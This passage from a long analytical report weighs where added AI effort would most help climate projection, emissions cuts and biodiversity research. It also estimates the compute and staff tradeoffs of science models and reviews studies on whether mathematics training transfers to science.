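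The same difficulty affects local projections. Planners need projections for a particular valley or city, and researchers increasingly use AI to add that detail to coarse global ones. RealClimate (2026) warned in January that the training data for this step don't represent a warmer climate either. It also raised concern that administrators will replace older methods with AI to save money, even though using both would show where they disagree.

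### What would help climate projection

Researchers have proposed ways to fix this problem. *Variable Masking* hides some of the emulator's inputs during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Combined with another adjustment, this improved results on unfamiliar climates. Schmidt describes a more ambitious idea from a workshop in Seattle, in which modellers would run physics-based simulations with many sudden, almost random changes in ocean temperature. Such oceans could never exist, but an emulator trained on them couldn't rely on persistence and might learn what makes the air warm. The work would need supercomputer time, and the people who know how to run the physics-based models would have to use them in new ways.

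General-purpose models are helping too, although nobody trained them for climate science. Translating a climate model from Fortran into a language that runs well on AI chips used to take years and millions of dollars, so most groups never tried. Schmidt reports that in August 2026 researchers showed that AI agents could quickly translate a complete ocean model without compromising its physics. Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026) summarises a meeting where Stephan Hoyer, a computational scientist, said Claude had taken a couple of hours to add a feature to a model of the atmosphere, which he had thought might take a doctoral student three months.

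AI can also speed up reviews of existing research. The Star's *AI ‘scientists’ help human ones answer urgent climate questions* (2026) describes a team led by DeepMind that used Gemini to review 79 papers on the Atlantic current that helps keep northern Europe mild. The scientists spent a combined 46 hours on the review, about a tenth of the usual time. The AI supplied 42% of the final text, under close supervision.

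These examples support the view that climate science will benefit from AI progress without any steering. Companies made their models good at programming because software pays, and climate scientists got a faster way to modernise old code. But agents don't supply the missing data about a warmer world, and Hoyer said it would also be hard to train them to run a research programme over several years. Another speaker at Columbia warned that translated code can contain errors nobody notices, so someone who understands the original still has to check it.

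Projection therefore passes the test for more AI effort, but only of a particular kind. Training larger emulators on the same reanalysis would probably improve projections little. Paying climate modellers to produce better training simulations, translate old code and test emulators on unfamiliar conditions could improve them a lot. Private investors have little reason to fund this work, because the results come slowly and anyone can use them, and Schmidt mentions that public budgets are shrinking. No one has measured the social return, so this is a judgement based on a known obstacle, a plausible way to remove it, and tests that would show within a year or two whether the funding was helping.

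### How much AI could cut emissions

The most cited estimate comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, in *Energy and AI* (2025). The IEA calculates that if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing AI uses, they would emit about 1.4 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide in 2035, or around 5% of the energy sector's emissions. The estimate excludes any scientific breakthroughs and assumes a rate of adoption that the agency didn't see happening. The IEA warned that the effect could be marginal without better access to data, digital infrastructure and skills.

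Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, give a higher estimate of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They include food and greenhouse gases besides carbon dioxide, and they assume that AI makes people take up cleaner products faster. About 1.8 billion tonnes come from electricity, mainly because AI would get more power out of wind and solar farms. Cars account for 0.5 to 0.6 billion. The rest, between 0.9 and 3 billion, would come from replacing meat and dairy with alternative proteins. More than half of the upper estimate therefore depends on what people choose to eat, which AI can't determine even though it may help to make better substitutes.

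| Estimate | Greenhouse gases per year |
|---|---|
| Saved by AI in 2035 (IEA) | 1.4 billion tonnes, if existing uses spread widely |
| Saved by AI in 2035 (Stern and colleagues) | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes, in power, food and cars |
| Emitted through all data centres' electricity use, 2024 (IEA) | About 0.18 billion tonnes |
| The same in 2035 (IEA) | 0.3 to 0.5 billion tonnes |
| Added by AI and data centres in 2035 (Stern and colleagues) | 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes |

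In both studies, the possible savings are larger than the emissions from data centres. But the data centres are already running, and the savings depend on conditions that may not be met. Galaz and colleagues note that analyses that find a net benefit assume supportive climate policies and targeted investment.

Carbon Brief's *Cited 24 November 2026* (2026) reports more recent figures from a study of over 400 of the largest US data centres. They used 1.8% of the country's electricity between May 2024 and April 2025, about half of it from fossil fuels, and caused around 26 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. That is less than a thousandth of the world's energy-related emissions. The emissions total excludes smaller data centres and chip manufacturing, but includes a lot of computing unrelated to AI.

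The figure is also sure to rise. Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), an essay by the investor Andrew Beebe, says Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $420 billion on data-centre infrastructure in 2025 and should spend about $745 billion in 2026. Beebe expects data centres to use 3% to 5% of the world's electricity by 2030. According to an analysis cited by eNCA, gas will power many of the new data centres in the United States. Another study in Carbon Brief's round-up found that coal plants close to recently built data centres are significantly less likely to retire. Estimating a data centre's emissions as a share of the grid's average would miss that effect.

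None of this is a strong reason to withhold AI from climate research, which uses very little computing by comparison. DeepMind's 1,000 hurricane forecasts take less than 17 hours on one chip. Even if the chip and its cooling drew a kilowatt, the forecasts would use less than a third of the energy in a typical electric car's fully charged battery. If a funder moves existing chips from one use to another, total emissions barely change. The footprint matters more for a proposal to build new data centres on the grounds that AI might one day reduce emissions.

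### Deployment, not discovery

A more serious objection is that emissions stay high because clean technology is built too slowly, not because knowledge is lacking. Engineers already know how to make wind and solar farms, batteries, heat pumps and electric cars, but permits, grid connections, financing and political opposition delay their deployment. One of the studies that Carbon Brief lists found that China could meet its projected electricity demand without building more coal plants by tripling its renewable capacity and adding storage, neither of which requires a discovery.

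Permits can delay a solar farm the way slow experiments delay laboratory research, and AI that designed the farm instantly would not shorten the wait. The IEA's estimate is also consistent with the objection, since all of its savings come from existing AI uses that companies haven't adopted.

The best reply is that AI can sometimes ease these delays. New power lines are among the slowest things to build, but the IEA estimates that sensors and AI-based management could free as much as 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity on existing lines. Operators usually set a line's limit for bad conditions, so it can safely carry more when the weather is cool or windy. Better forecasts of the next day's wind and solar power also help grid operators keep fewer gas plants running in reserve.

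Forecasts can also help reduce warming from aircraft. The ice clouds that form behind planes trap heat, and they form only in air that is cold and humid enough. Beebe describes a 17-week trial in 2024 in which Google tested a system for avoiding these clouds on 2,400 transatlantic American Airlines flights. An airline could use such a system without new aircraft or fuel, though it would have to change some routes.

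The reply is weaker on materials. A cheaper battery or a better way to capture carbon dioxide would make deployment easier, because governments can more easily promote something that saves voters money. But new materials must go through the same slow laboratory tests as GNoME's crystals, and factories take years to build. AI's work on materials may be very valuable by the 2040s but have little effect on emissions in the next ten years.

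The deployment objection shows that AI can't solve most of the problem, but the test concerns only the next unit of effort. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, bringing about just 1% of the IEA's estimated emissions savings would be worth $2.8 billion a year. A small team could produce far more value this way than by building another coding assistant, even if most of the problem remained.

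The test for an AI project is whether its savings would happen, and whether they would have happened anyway. A grid operator that saves fuel by using AI has a reason to buy the software without a subsidy. A utility that earns its profits by building new lines may not want to get more out of the old ones, and better software won't change that. Cutting emissions therefore fails the test as a general goal for AI effort, but a single project can pass if a grid operator, airline or ministry has agreed to use the result and wouldn't have paid for it alone. If no one has agreed to use it, the money would probably do more good paying planning officers to process permits.

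## Biodiversity: where observations are missing

AI weather models could learn from a record that describes the whole atmosphere for every hour since 1940, but nobody has kept such a record of living things. Most data on biodiversity, the variety of genes, species and ecosystems, are sightings that somebody happened to report. More AI effort can help a lot where biologists have more observations than they can process, but much less where nobody has made any.

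### What nobody has recorded

Pollock, Kitzes and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence to fill global shortfalls in biodiversity knowledge*, describe seven gaps in what biologists know. The most basic is not knowing which species exist. Taxonomists have described and named about 2 million of an estimated 8.7 million species, not counting bacteria and similar microbes. The pace of naming hasn't increased since the 2000s, and Pollock and colleagues call taxonomy severely underfunded. Even at 20,000 new names a year, naming the remaining 6.7 million species would take 335 years.

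Biologists don't know where many named species live, how many individuals there are, or how they interact with other species. Counting a species is harder than finding it, because an estimate has to account for the animals nobody saw, which takes repeated visits. Interactions are even harder to record. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), which pools sightings from museums, researchers and amateurs, has more than 3.7 billion records of where species occurred. GloBI, a database of which species eat, pollinate or infect which others, has far fewer. *Towards ecologically meaningful foundation models*, by Gardiner, Cerbone and colleagues, gives its total as 6 million records in one place and 20 million in another.

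Most species have very few recorded sightings, even though the total runs to billions. *OCELOT* (van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a mapping model built from 2.9 billion usable GBIF records of 480,000 species. Removing repeat sightings of the same species at the same place on the same day left 2.07 billion. The most recorded species had 20.9 million records, the 50,000th had 600 and the 100,000th had 132. The remaining 380,000 species shared about 7 million records, or fewer than 20 each on average.

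The sightings also come from a small part of the world. They fall into 29.7 million squares, each about 600 metres across. Even if these were all on land, they would cover only about 7% of the world's land. Pollock and colleagues report that the records are skewed towards popular birds, the Northern Hemisphere and places within a kilometre of a road. Fungi and the deep ocean are among the worst covered.

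Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Enhancing nature's contributions to people* finds that AI research on nature also concentrates on richer countries, while Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and sub-Saharan Africa, which are exceptionally rich in species, get less attention. A model trained mostly on data about temperate animals may do badly in a tropical forest, where conservationists often need it most.

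### Naming what a sensor picks up

Sensors can collect observations where few people go. A camera trap takes a picture when an animal passes, and a microphone can record a forest for weeks. Satellites photograph habitat and occasionally animals, and have revealed previously unknown colonies of emperor penguins. Biologists can also filter DNA that animals have shed into water or soil and compare it with a reference library. All of these methods except satellites require someone to visit the site.

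The next step is to identify the species. *BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 214 million images to match each picture to the organism's name, including its genus and family. The model identifies a new photograph by comparing it with every name on a list and picking the closest match. Users can therefore try it without supplying examples, though a few labelled pictures of each species can improve it.

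| Test of BioCLIP 2 | Correct with no examples | Correct with five examples per species |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (PlantNet) | 96.8% | 94.4% |
| Rare species | 76.8% | 77.2% |
| North American birds | 74.9% | 92.4% |
| Camera traps (average of five datasets) | 53.9% | 67.7% |
| Plankton | 3.9% | 50.5% |

The model did better on rare species than on camera-trap images, which suggests that an animal's rarity affects accuracy less than how well people have photographed it. The model may recognise a threatened parrot in a clear photo more easily than a common deer at night with its head out of the frame. Only about 618,000 of the training images, or 0.3%, came from camera traps.

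The training set includes 77% of the species that conservationists have assessed as threatened, but they can only assess species that have been named. One of the training set's sources is BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of insect images, 93% of which have no species label. A better image model could group insects that look alike and flag unusual ones, but a taxonomist would still have to examine specimens, decide whether a group is a new species and, if so, describe it.

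Sound models have improved in a similar way. van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Perch 2.0*, report the best results at the time on two standard benchmarks for animal sounds. The model learned from recordings of 14,597 species, almost none of them marine mammals. Yet Burns, Harrell and colleagues (2025), in *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks*, trained a small classifier on top of it with a few labelled recordings and found that it generally beat other models at telling whale sounds apart. This is encouraging for species with few recordings, though it doesn't help with species that make no sound.

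Automatic identification of song is already good enough to use in surveys of some birds. Pollock and colleagues cite work in which it led to abundance estimates similar to those from human surveyors.

### A survey with a million images

These tools can save a lot of time and money. Suppose a team puts 200 cameras in a forest for a year and collects a million images. Wind and moving grass trigger most of them, so only 300,000 show an animal. Someone who sorts 500 images an hour needs 2,000 hours, about a working year, to sort them all, which costs $50,000 at $25 an hour.

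Software can discard the empty images and name the animals in the rest. Suppose people then check the 100,000 animal images that the software is least sure about. That is a third of the animal images, and BioCLIP 2 got roughly the same share wrong in camera-trap tests with five examples per species. Checking them takes 200 hours, so the software saves 1,800 hours and $45,000.

The fieldwork costs the same as before. If each camera costs $400 and a crew visits each one four times at $150 a visit, a team with 200 cameras spends $200,000 before anyone looks at a picture.

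| Cost | People sort every image | Software sorts and people check |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Field visits | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Sorting and checking | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $205,000 |

Sorting time falls by 90%, but the total cost falls by only 18%, ignoring the small cost of computing. Even perfect software would save only another $5,000. With the original budget, the team could run about 44 more cameras. It would also have results after five weeks of checking instead of a year of sorting, which may matter more than the money if the animals are at risk.

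Rare animals need separate checks. Suppose 50 of the roughly 300,000 images show a rare cat. Software that recognises the cat 90% of the time will find 45 of them. If it also mistakes 0.1% of the other animals for the cat, it will add about 300 false sightings, so only 13% of its reported cats will be real. A person can check all 345 reports in under an hour, but might have to go through all the remaining images to find the five the software missed.

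### From sightings to a map

A map of sightings mostly shows where people went. The model behind *OCELOT* treats the rate at which people report species *s* at place *x* as

*λ*<sub>s</sub>(*x*) = *α*<sub>s</sub>(*x*) × *e*<sub>s</sub>(*x*),

where *α* is how much the species occurs there and *e* is how hard people looked for it. If there are no reports, either factor could be zero, so the species may be absent or nobody may have looked.

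OCELOT avoids this problem by assuming that people look equally hard for every species at a given place. The effort cancels out when the model calculates each species' share of the sightings there. If foxes account for 10 of 1,000 sightings beside a road and 1 of 10 in a remote forest, their share is 1% by the road and 10% in the forest, even though the road has more fox records. The assumption fails where visitors photograph orchids and ignore moss. The model also calculates only shares, so a park manager can't use it to find out how many foxes there are.

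OCELOT fills in unvisited places using AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model that condenses a year of satellite and other data about each 10-metre square of land into a short code. Places with similar land cover and seasons get similar codes, so a mapping model can learn which codes go with a species and look for them elsewhere. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) reports that across 15 mapping tests the model's errors were about 24% smaller than those of the next-best method. The advantage fell to 10% with only ten labelled examples per category and to 4% with one, so the model helps least where ground observations are scarcest. Most of the tests concerned land cover and crops. The closest to a test on wild species covered 39 genera of American trees.

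van Merriënboer and colleagues tested OCELOT by hiding all the sightings in blocks up to 600 kilometres across, then having it rank places in those blocks for each species. Adding the satellite codes raised its score by 51%, but only from 0.076 to 0.115, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also let rare species borrow information from their relatives, which raised the score for rare species from 0.072 to 0.075. The test is harsh, because the model loses points for predicting a species where it lives but nobody has reported it. Even so, a low score gives a ministry little reason to rely on the map in an unvisited region.

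An independent test found a smaller benefit in well-studied places. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Location Encoding Methods for Species Distribution Modelling* (Lange and Mac Aodha, 2026) compared AlphaEarth with a baseline that ignores habitat and ranks places by their distance from the nearest known sighting. For 37 British bats and butterflies, the baseline scored 0.66 out of 1 and AlphaEarth scored 0.68 to 0.70. For 54 Californian amphibians and snakes, the baseline scored 0.54 and AlphaEarth scored 0.63 to 0.67. These gains may be overstated, because AlphaEarth's training used GBIF records that could include the test species.

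Maps can also mislead the identification software. Suppose a photograph alone gives a 60% chance of species A and 40% of species B, but sightings of A are only a tenth as common at that site as elsewhere, while B is as common as usual. Software that uses the map multiplies 0.6 by 0.1 and 0.4 by 1, and the chance of A falls to 13%. This adjustment normally prevents mistakes, but if A has just moved in because the climate has warmed, the software will probably reject the sighting that would have revealed the change.

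### Forecasts and decisions

OCELOT makes a single map that doesn't change with the seasons or over the years. Forecasters often take a model of where a species lives now, put in the climate expected in 2070 and see which places would suit the species. This assumes that the species can reach those places and find food there. It also assumes that where the species lives today shows which conditions it can tolerate, but a competitor or a mountain range may be keeping it out of other areas. Laboratory experiments on tolerance can help determine whether climate or something else limits where a species lives, but biologists have done them for only some species.

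Forecasts so far are poor even for quantities that sensors measure directly. Gardiner and colleagues cite a forecasting challenge on water temperature and dissolved oxygen in American lakes, in which only a minority of models beat simple baselines. Predicting which species will survive in those lakes should be harder, because survival also depends on interactions that nobody has recorded.

Some decisions don't need a forecast. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, Indigenous groups in the Brazilian Amazon have used drones and AI monitoring to protect their territory from illegal miners. This works if someone can respond when the system detects a miner. In Kolkata, India, an AI analysis found that 60% of the benefits people get from the city's wetlands were under threat. Planners could use this finding to decide where to allow building, but it doesn't show that they did.

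Researchers have also used AI to estimate the extinction risk of species that conservationists know too little about to assess, and one such study predicted that more than half of them were threatened. Such an estimate can help conservationists decide which species to survey first, but it is weaker grounds for refusing a building permit, because the model was trained on better-known species that may differ from the neglected ones. The Stockholm Resilience Centre reports that only about half of the models that predict nature's benefits to people state how uncertain they are.

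### When a map helps poachers

A map that helps conservationists find a rare orchid or tortoise can also help collectors find it. Pollock and colleagues warn that accurate predictions of where threatened species live could encourage poaching and the wildlife trade.

The main safeguard is to blur locations. GBIF publishes only approximate positions for species that its partners have flagged as sensitive, and van Merriënboer and colleagues say that OCELOT inherits this protection because it learns from the blurred records. This protects the sightings themselves, but a detailed habitat map might undo some of the blurring. For example, if GBIF gives a plant's position only to within a square 10 kilometres wide, and satellite data show that 5% of the square is suitable habitat, a poacher has to search 5 square kilometres instead of 100.

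Blurring also makes maps less accurate for the species that most need protection, and it only works for species that someone has flagged. Collectors may seek out a newly discovered species before anyone flags it. A project that covers valuable species should therefore have someone try to find them using its maps before publication. If that person succeeds, the project can publish a coarser map and give the detailed one only to people who need it, such as rangers.

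Cameras and microphones can help rangers catch poachers, but they also record people who live nearby. Pollock and colleagues think strong laws may be needed to stop governments or others from using these networks for wider surveillance.

### The Oxford roadmap

In November 2026 an international team published a plan to build a much more ambitious kind of model, the ecological foundation model. Each one would learn from photographs, sounds, DNA, satellite data, sightings and known interactions together. According to the University of Oxford's *Scientists set out roadmap for the next generation of AI in ecology*, the plan came out of a four-day workshop at the university in September 2025, which the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences funded.

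In their roadmap, Gardiner and colleagues propose converting each kind of data into a common format and then hiding parts of it from the model during training. The model might receive a bird's song and location and have to predict its DNA or appearance. To do that well, it would have to learn how the different kinds of data relate. Researchers could then adapt it to particular tasks, such as predicting which flowers a little-studied insect visits, based on its relatives, its body shape and the plants in its range. Gardiner and colleagues also call for the model to express its uncertainty and for ecologists to check its results against established theory.

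The team counts more than 10 billion ecological records and argues that this could be enough if researchers can clean and combine them. That seems plausible for common species. It is less convincing for interactions between species, because a model can't distinguish an insect that avoids a flower from one whose visits nobody recorded. The team acknowledges this and warns that a model trained on today's records could entrench their biases. It calls for investment in under-represented regions and groups of species, and for Indigenous and local communities to keep control of their knowledge.

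The roadmap doesn't present a working model, so it shows what specialists want to try, but not whether the approach will work. A funder could begin with one group that has good records, such as European bees. Researchers could hide some known flower visits and test whether the combined model predicts them better than a simple model based on the insects' closest relatives.

### Observers, taxonomists, land or more AI

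Biodiversity research merits more AI effort mainly where data already exist and nobody has had time to go through them. Pollock and colleagues see unused potential in museum specimens, government reports and consultants' surveys, which language models could search for records of where species live and what they eat. Photographs of one species often show another in the background. This work mostly needs existing models, access to the archives and biologists to check the results.

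More computing alone would do little. OCELOT trained in about 20 hours on one chip, using satellite codes that Google had already produced. Better identification software would still help a lot with plankton and many insects. For the camera survey, however, further improvement could save at most $5,000. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, it would take at least 40 such surveys to recover one year's cost. The same money would pay for about 195 more cameras, including fieldwork and checking.

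More observers would help most in places that people rarely visit, and AI can help choose those places. *Laura Pollock examines the ‘Wallacean gap’ and how to close it* reports Pollock's advice to send them where new records would most reduce uncertainty. Ten sightings from an unvisited forest might change a model's map of where species live far more than another thousand sightings of a common garden bird would. Carbon Pulse's *Experts call for data, open models to advance AI in conservation* (2025) describes a report that calls investment in primary data collection critical. A competition for AI projects, such as the Bezos Earth Fund's, could require applicants to spend part of the money on new observations.

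Taxonomists take years to train and are hard to replace. In *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, a panel of 27 specialists chose 21 promising uses of AI from a list of 104, but they also worried that conservationists would lose essential skills. If fewer biologists learn to tell beetles apart, fewer will be able to label the images used to train identification software or notice when it is wrong. A grant for insect identification software could reasonably include a taxonomist's salary.

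Money for this work could instead protect land. Suppose a ministry has $10 million to buy habitat, and better maps would let it protect 10% more species for the same price. The maps are worth about $1 million to the ministry, and any money beyond that would do more good buying land. If only one valley is for sale and the ministry already intends to buy it, the maps are worth nothing for that decision.

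## What is given up elsewhere

Directing AI effort toward the natural sciences has an opportunity cost, which is the value of what the same effort would have produced elsewhere. It can be close to nothing or very large. A weather model takes so little computing that providing it would hardly affect a leading AI company's other work, but losing the people who know how to build one might set that work back badly.

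### What runs out and what doesn't

An hour of chip time used to train a weather model can't also be used to train a coding assistant. Economists call such a resource rival, because one use of it rules out another. Laboratory time is rival too. Huxiu's *深度对话：AI for Science 爆发了，但真正的天花板还没到* (2026), an account of an interview with the former DeepMind scientist Cao Yuan, describes A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in California. A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, about 21 a day, and made 36 of the 57 materials its researchers wanted. Whenever its robots test an AI's suggestion, a chemist with a different idea has to wait.

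Using a model's skills in one field doesn't leave less of them for others. Once general-purpose models could program well, climate scientists used them to translate an old ocean model, which took nothing away from software companies. Data can be shared as well. IFP, a US think tank, points out that the datasets behind specialist models can also be used to train general-purpose ones, so funding measurements doesn't require choosing between the two.

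Using a shared skill still takes compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI scaling* that demand for AI models' output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. An agent working overnight on an ecologist's data may therefore displace one that a paying customer wanted.

Using chips for science doesn't necessarily take them away from the leading AI companies. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. The share was probably still under half with the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included. A weather service that trains a model on its own chips takes no compute directly from these companies, though it competes with them to buy the chips. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories' share to grow, which would make the competition more direct.

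Skilled people are harder to share between projects than chips are. IFP notes that people who build successful science models tend to know both machine learning and the science. AlphaFold's John Jumper has a doctorate in theoretical chemistry, and one of the lead researchers on DeepMind's weather model GenCast had worked on models of the global atmosphere. Companies compete hard for such people. According to Huxiu, Jumper had left Google for Anthropic by August 2026.

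Work on AI may also take scientists' time away from other research in their own fields. A climate modeller who spends two years building an AI emulator isn't improving the physics-based model that the emulator copies. A funder should count that lost work along with anything the AI companies give up.

### How small a science model can be

Some of the best science models are far smaller than the models behind chatbots. Stanford HAI reports that MSAPairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters, beat the previous leading methods on ProteinGym, a benchmark that tests predictions about proteins. The genomics model GPN-Star also outperformed a model 200 times its size.

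Small models can do this because they have a narrow task and well-chosen inputs. MSAPairformer, for example, takes the aligned sequences of related proteins as input. If one position has stayed the same in hundreds of species, a mutation there is probably harmful. The model can infer that from its input, whereas a model that is given only one sequence must have learned it in training.

Larger models can still be useful when a smaller one beats them on one benchmark. Evo 2, a DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters, can also write new stretches of DNA. But a funder who wants to know which mutations matter may not need a bigger model.

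### What the training costs

IFP estimates that training GenCast took 32 of Google's AI chips for five days and cost about $10,000. Evo 2 needed 2,000 Nvidia chips, and its final training run would have cost about $10 million if Nvidia hadn't provided them.

The cost of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, has to be worked out from the number of calculations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of them were among the most capable models anywhere. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, added that outside estimates had typically been too high. Epoch AI converts operations into dollars with the formula

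cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. The Nvidia chip in the formula has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>. If it runs at 40% of that and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million. Grok 4, from xAI, is the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, at about five times as many operations.

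| Model | Approximate cost of final training run | Compared with a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast (weather) | $10,000 | 1/14,000 |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | $10 million | 1/14 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Up to $140 million | Up to 1 |
| Grok 4 | $700 million | 5 |

The dollar figures for Claude and Grok depend on the assumed price and utilisation, but they are plausible. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to track the most expensive training run to date, which as of July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

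The final training run is only part of what a model costs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies use a lot of their compute on experiments to find the best way to train before they commit to a long run. In an older analysis of models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost and energy 2% to 6%.

Staff can make up nearly all of the cost of a small science model. Ten researchers at $300,000 each, working for a year on a weather model, would cost $3 million, or 300 times as much as GenCast's training. GenCast also learned from the ERA5 reanalysis, which European governments had already paid for. IFP warns that existing models already cover most of the easy opportunities of this kind, and that the remaining fields need new measurements. A soil model might cost as little to train as GenCast, but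 researchers would first have to collect soil samples.

### When the trade is negligible

One way to put a price on compute is to ask how long its loss would hold back general AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed many benchmarks on a single scale so that they could measure overall progress. They estimate that better methods make training about six times as efficient each year. A developer that gives up a share *x* of its compute can therefore still reach the same capability, but it has to wait for its methods to improve enough to make up the difference. In years, the wait is

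ln(1 / (1 − *x*)) / ln 6.

Giving up 1% of compute would cause a delay of about two days, 10% about three weeks, and half about four and a half months. If the developer took GenCast's $10,000 out of a $140 million training run, the delay would be around 20 minutes.

This probably underestimates how much a lasting cut in compute would slow AI progress, because methods improve through experiments, which also use compute. If 1% less compute made progress 1% slower, an advance that would otherwise take two years would arrive a week late. The estimate also leaves out the loss of researchers. *My picture of the present in AI*, a blog post about AI companies, suggests that better methods account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, so losing the people who invent them could matter more than losing a few percent of the chips.

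Specialist models on the scale of GenCast need too little compute to be a concern. Training a model on the scale of Evo 2 every few months would be a significant expense for a university but a modest one for a large AI company. The tradeoff becomes serious when a proposal would require a fixed share of every frontier training run, a new general-purpose model devoted to science, or the few people who could otherwise be leading the company's main project.

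### Whether mathematics and code make a model better at science

Practice in one field can improve a model in another, so a frontier training run isn't simply divided among fields. Researchers call this effect transfer, and several groups have measured it on small models. If exercises in mathematics and code make a model much better at science, a company can include few science exercises without giving up much scientific ability. It also loses little by adding science exercises if they help with everything else.

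*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models trained to reason. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to carry the gains over to other subjects. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of one 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics problems. One copy learned by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer, and another learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions.

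They then tested both copies on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The original model scored 42.6%. The copy that learned by trial and error scored 57.7%, and the one that imitated solutions scored 55.9%, even though their additional training included no science. On tasks that require little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, the average score rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with trial and error but fell to 21.1% with imitation. Training on mathematics can therefore improve a model's answers to science questions, but a poor choice of training method can badly damage its other abilities.

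The experiment doesn't show whether practice in science would have helped more. Yang, Wang and colleagues made that comparison in *When Domains Interact* (2026), using a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained separate copies by trial and error on 5,000 problems from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles.

| Training | Gain on a mathematics test | Gain on GPQA science questions |
|---|---|---|
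| Mathematics | 25.7 points | 9.0 points |
| Science | 20.8 points | 27.3 points |
| Logic | 24.2 points | 13.4 points |
| Puzzles | 18.2 points | 18.5 points |

Science practice improved the model's mathematics about four fifths as much as mathematics practice did. Mathematics practice improved its science only a third as much as science practice did, and less than puzzle practice did. On these numbers, a developer who replaces some mathematics practice with science practice gains more than it loses.

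But part of the 27-point science gain may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, since the science exercises had the same format as the test. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, probably because it often failed to give an answer that the grading program could read, and had reached only 19.6% after mathematics training. The mathematics result has a similar weakness. Nearly any practice raised the score by about 20 points, and the researchers suspect that the model had already picked up a lot of mathematics from text and needed only some practice to show it.

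The order of training also mattered. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science, slightly better in each than models trained on that subject alone. With the order reversed, it scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science, which is no better than guessing. Training on science before or after logic also lowered the logic score by 5 to 8 points. Mixing the subjects avoided most of this damage. A model trained on mathematics, science and puzzles together scored 41.6% in science, the best result. Its mathematics score was about 3 points below that of the model trained only on mathematics, which is a fair estimate of the loss from including science in this experiment.

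### Why more of the same may transfer less

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the weak transfer from mathematics. Its experiments used models of 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters and 1,000 problems from each of six fields, including mathematics, programming and science. Practice at reading tables raised scores on predicting what a program will do by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 points for the same amount of practice in mathematics.

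To see where transfer comes from, the researchers compared gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how the model's error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and training uses it to decide how to adjust the parameters. After a small training step on field *i*, the error in field *j* changes by approximately

−*η* (*g*<sub>i</sub> · *g*<sub>j</sub>),

where *g*<sub>i</sub> and *g*<sub>j</sub> are the gradients for the two fields and *η* is the size of the step. If the gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive, and practice in one field reduces the error in the other. If they point in opposite directions, practice in one makes the other worse.

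The gradients for mathematics and programming had little in common with those for the other fields, and sometimes pointed the opposite way. The researchers think this is because the models had already been trained on so much mathematics and code that further training only refined a skill they already had. They then built a training schedule that favours fields whose gradients help the others. It used mathematics least often, yet scores on the main mathematics test were slightly higher for one model and 5 points higher for the other than with an even mix. The average score over all 14 tests rose by about 2 points for both models.

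*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that a model practising ordinary conversation, with another model scoring its replies, improves at mathematics and code nearly as much as one that practises mathematics. But when a model is trained with a program that only checks whether answers are right, its improvement on open-ended tasks soon levels off. Much of science is open-ended, including deciding which experiment to run, so this is a reason to doubt that training on mathematics and code alone will be enough.

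All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the tests are mostly exams. The evidence from real research is more mixed. Better programming clearly helps where poor code is the obstacle. In a 2025 test reported by Stanford HAI, AI agents correctly answered 33% of questions about satellite observations of the Earth, and their code failed 58% of the time. But GPT-6 Astra did very well on research mathematics and poorly on *LabBench*, so a model can be very good at mathematics and still judge experiments rather poorly.

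Together, the experiments suggest that science benefits somewhat from training on mathematics and code, but would benefit more from its own share of training. They also suggest that a modest share would take very little away from the other fields. A large developer could check this on its own models in a few weeks, and a funder might reasonably ask it to.

### General capability first

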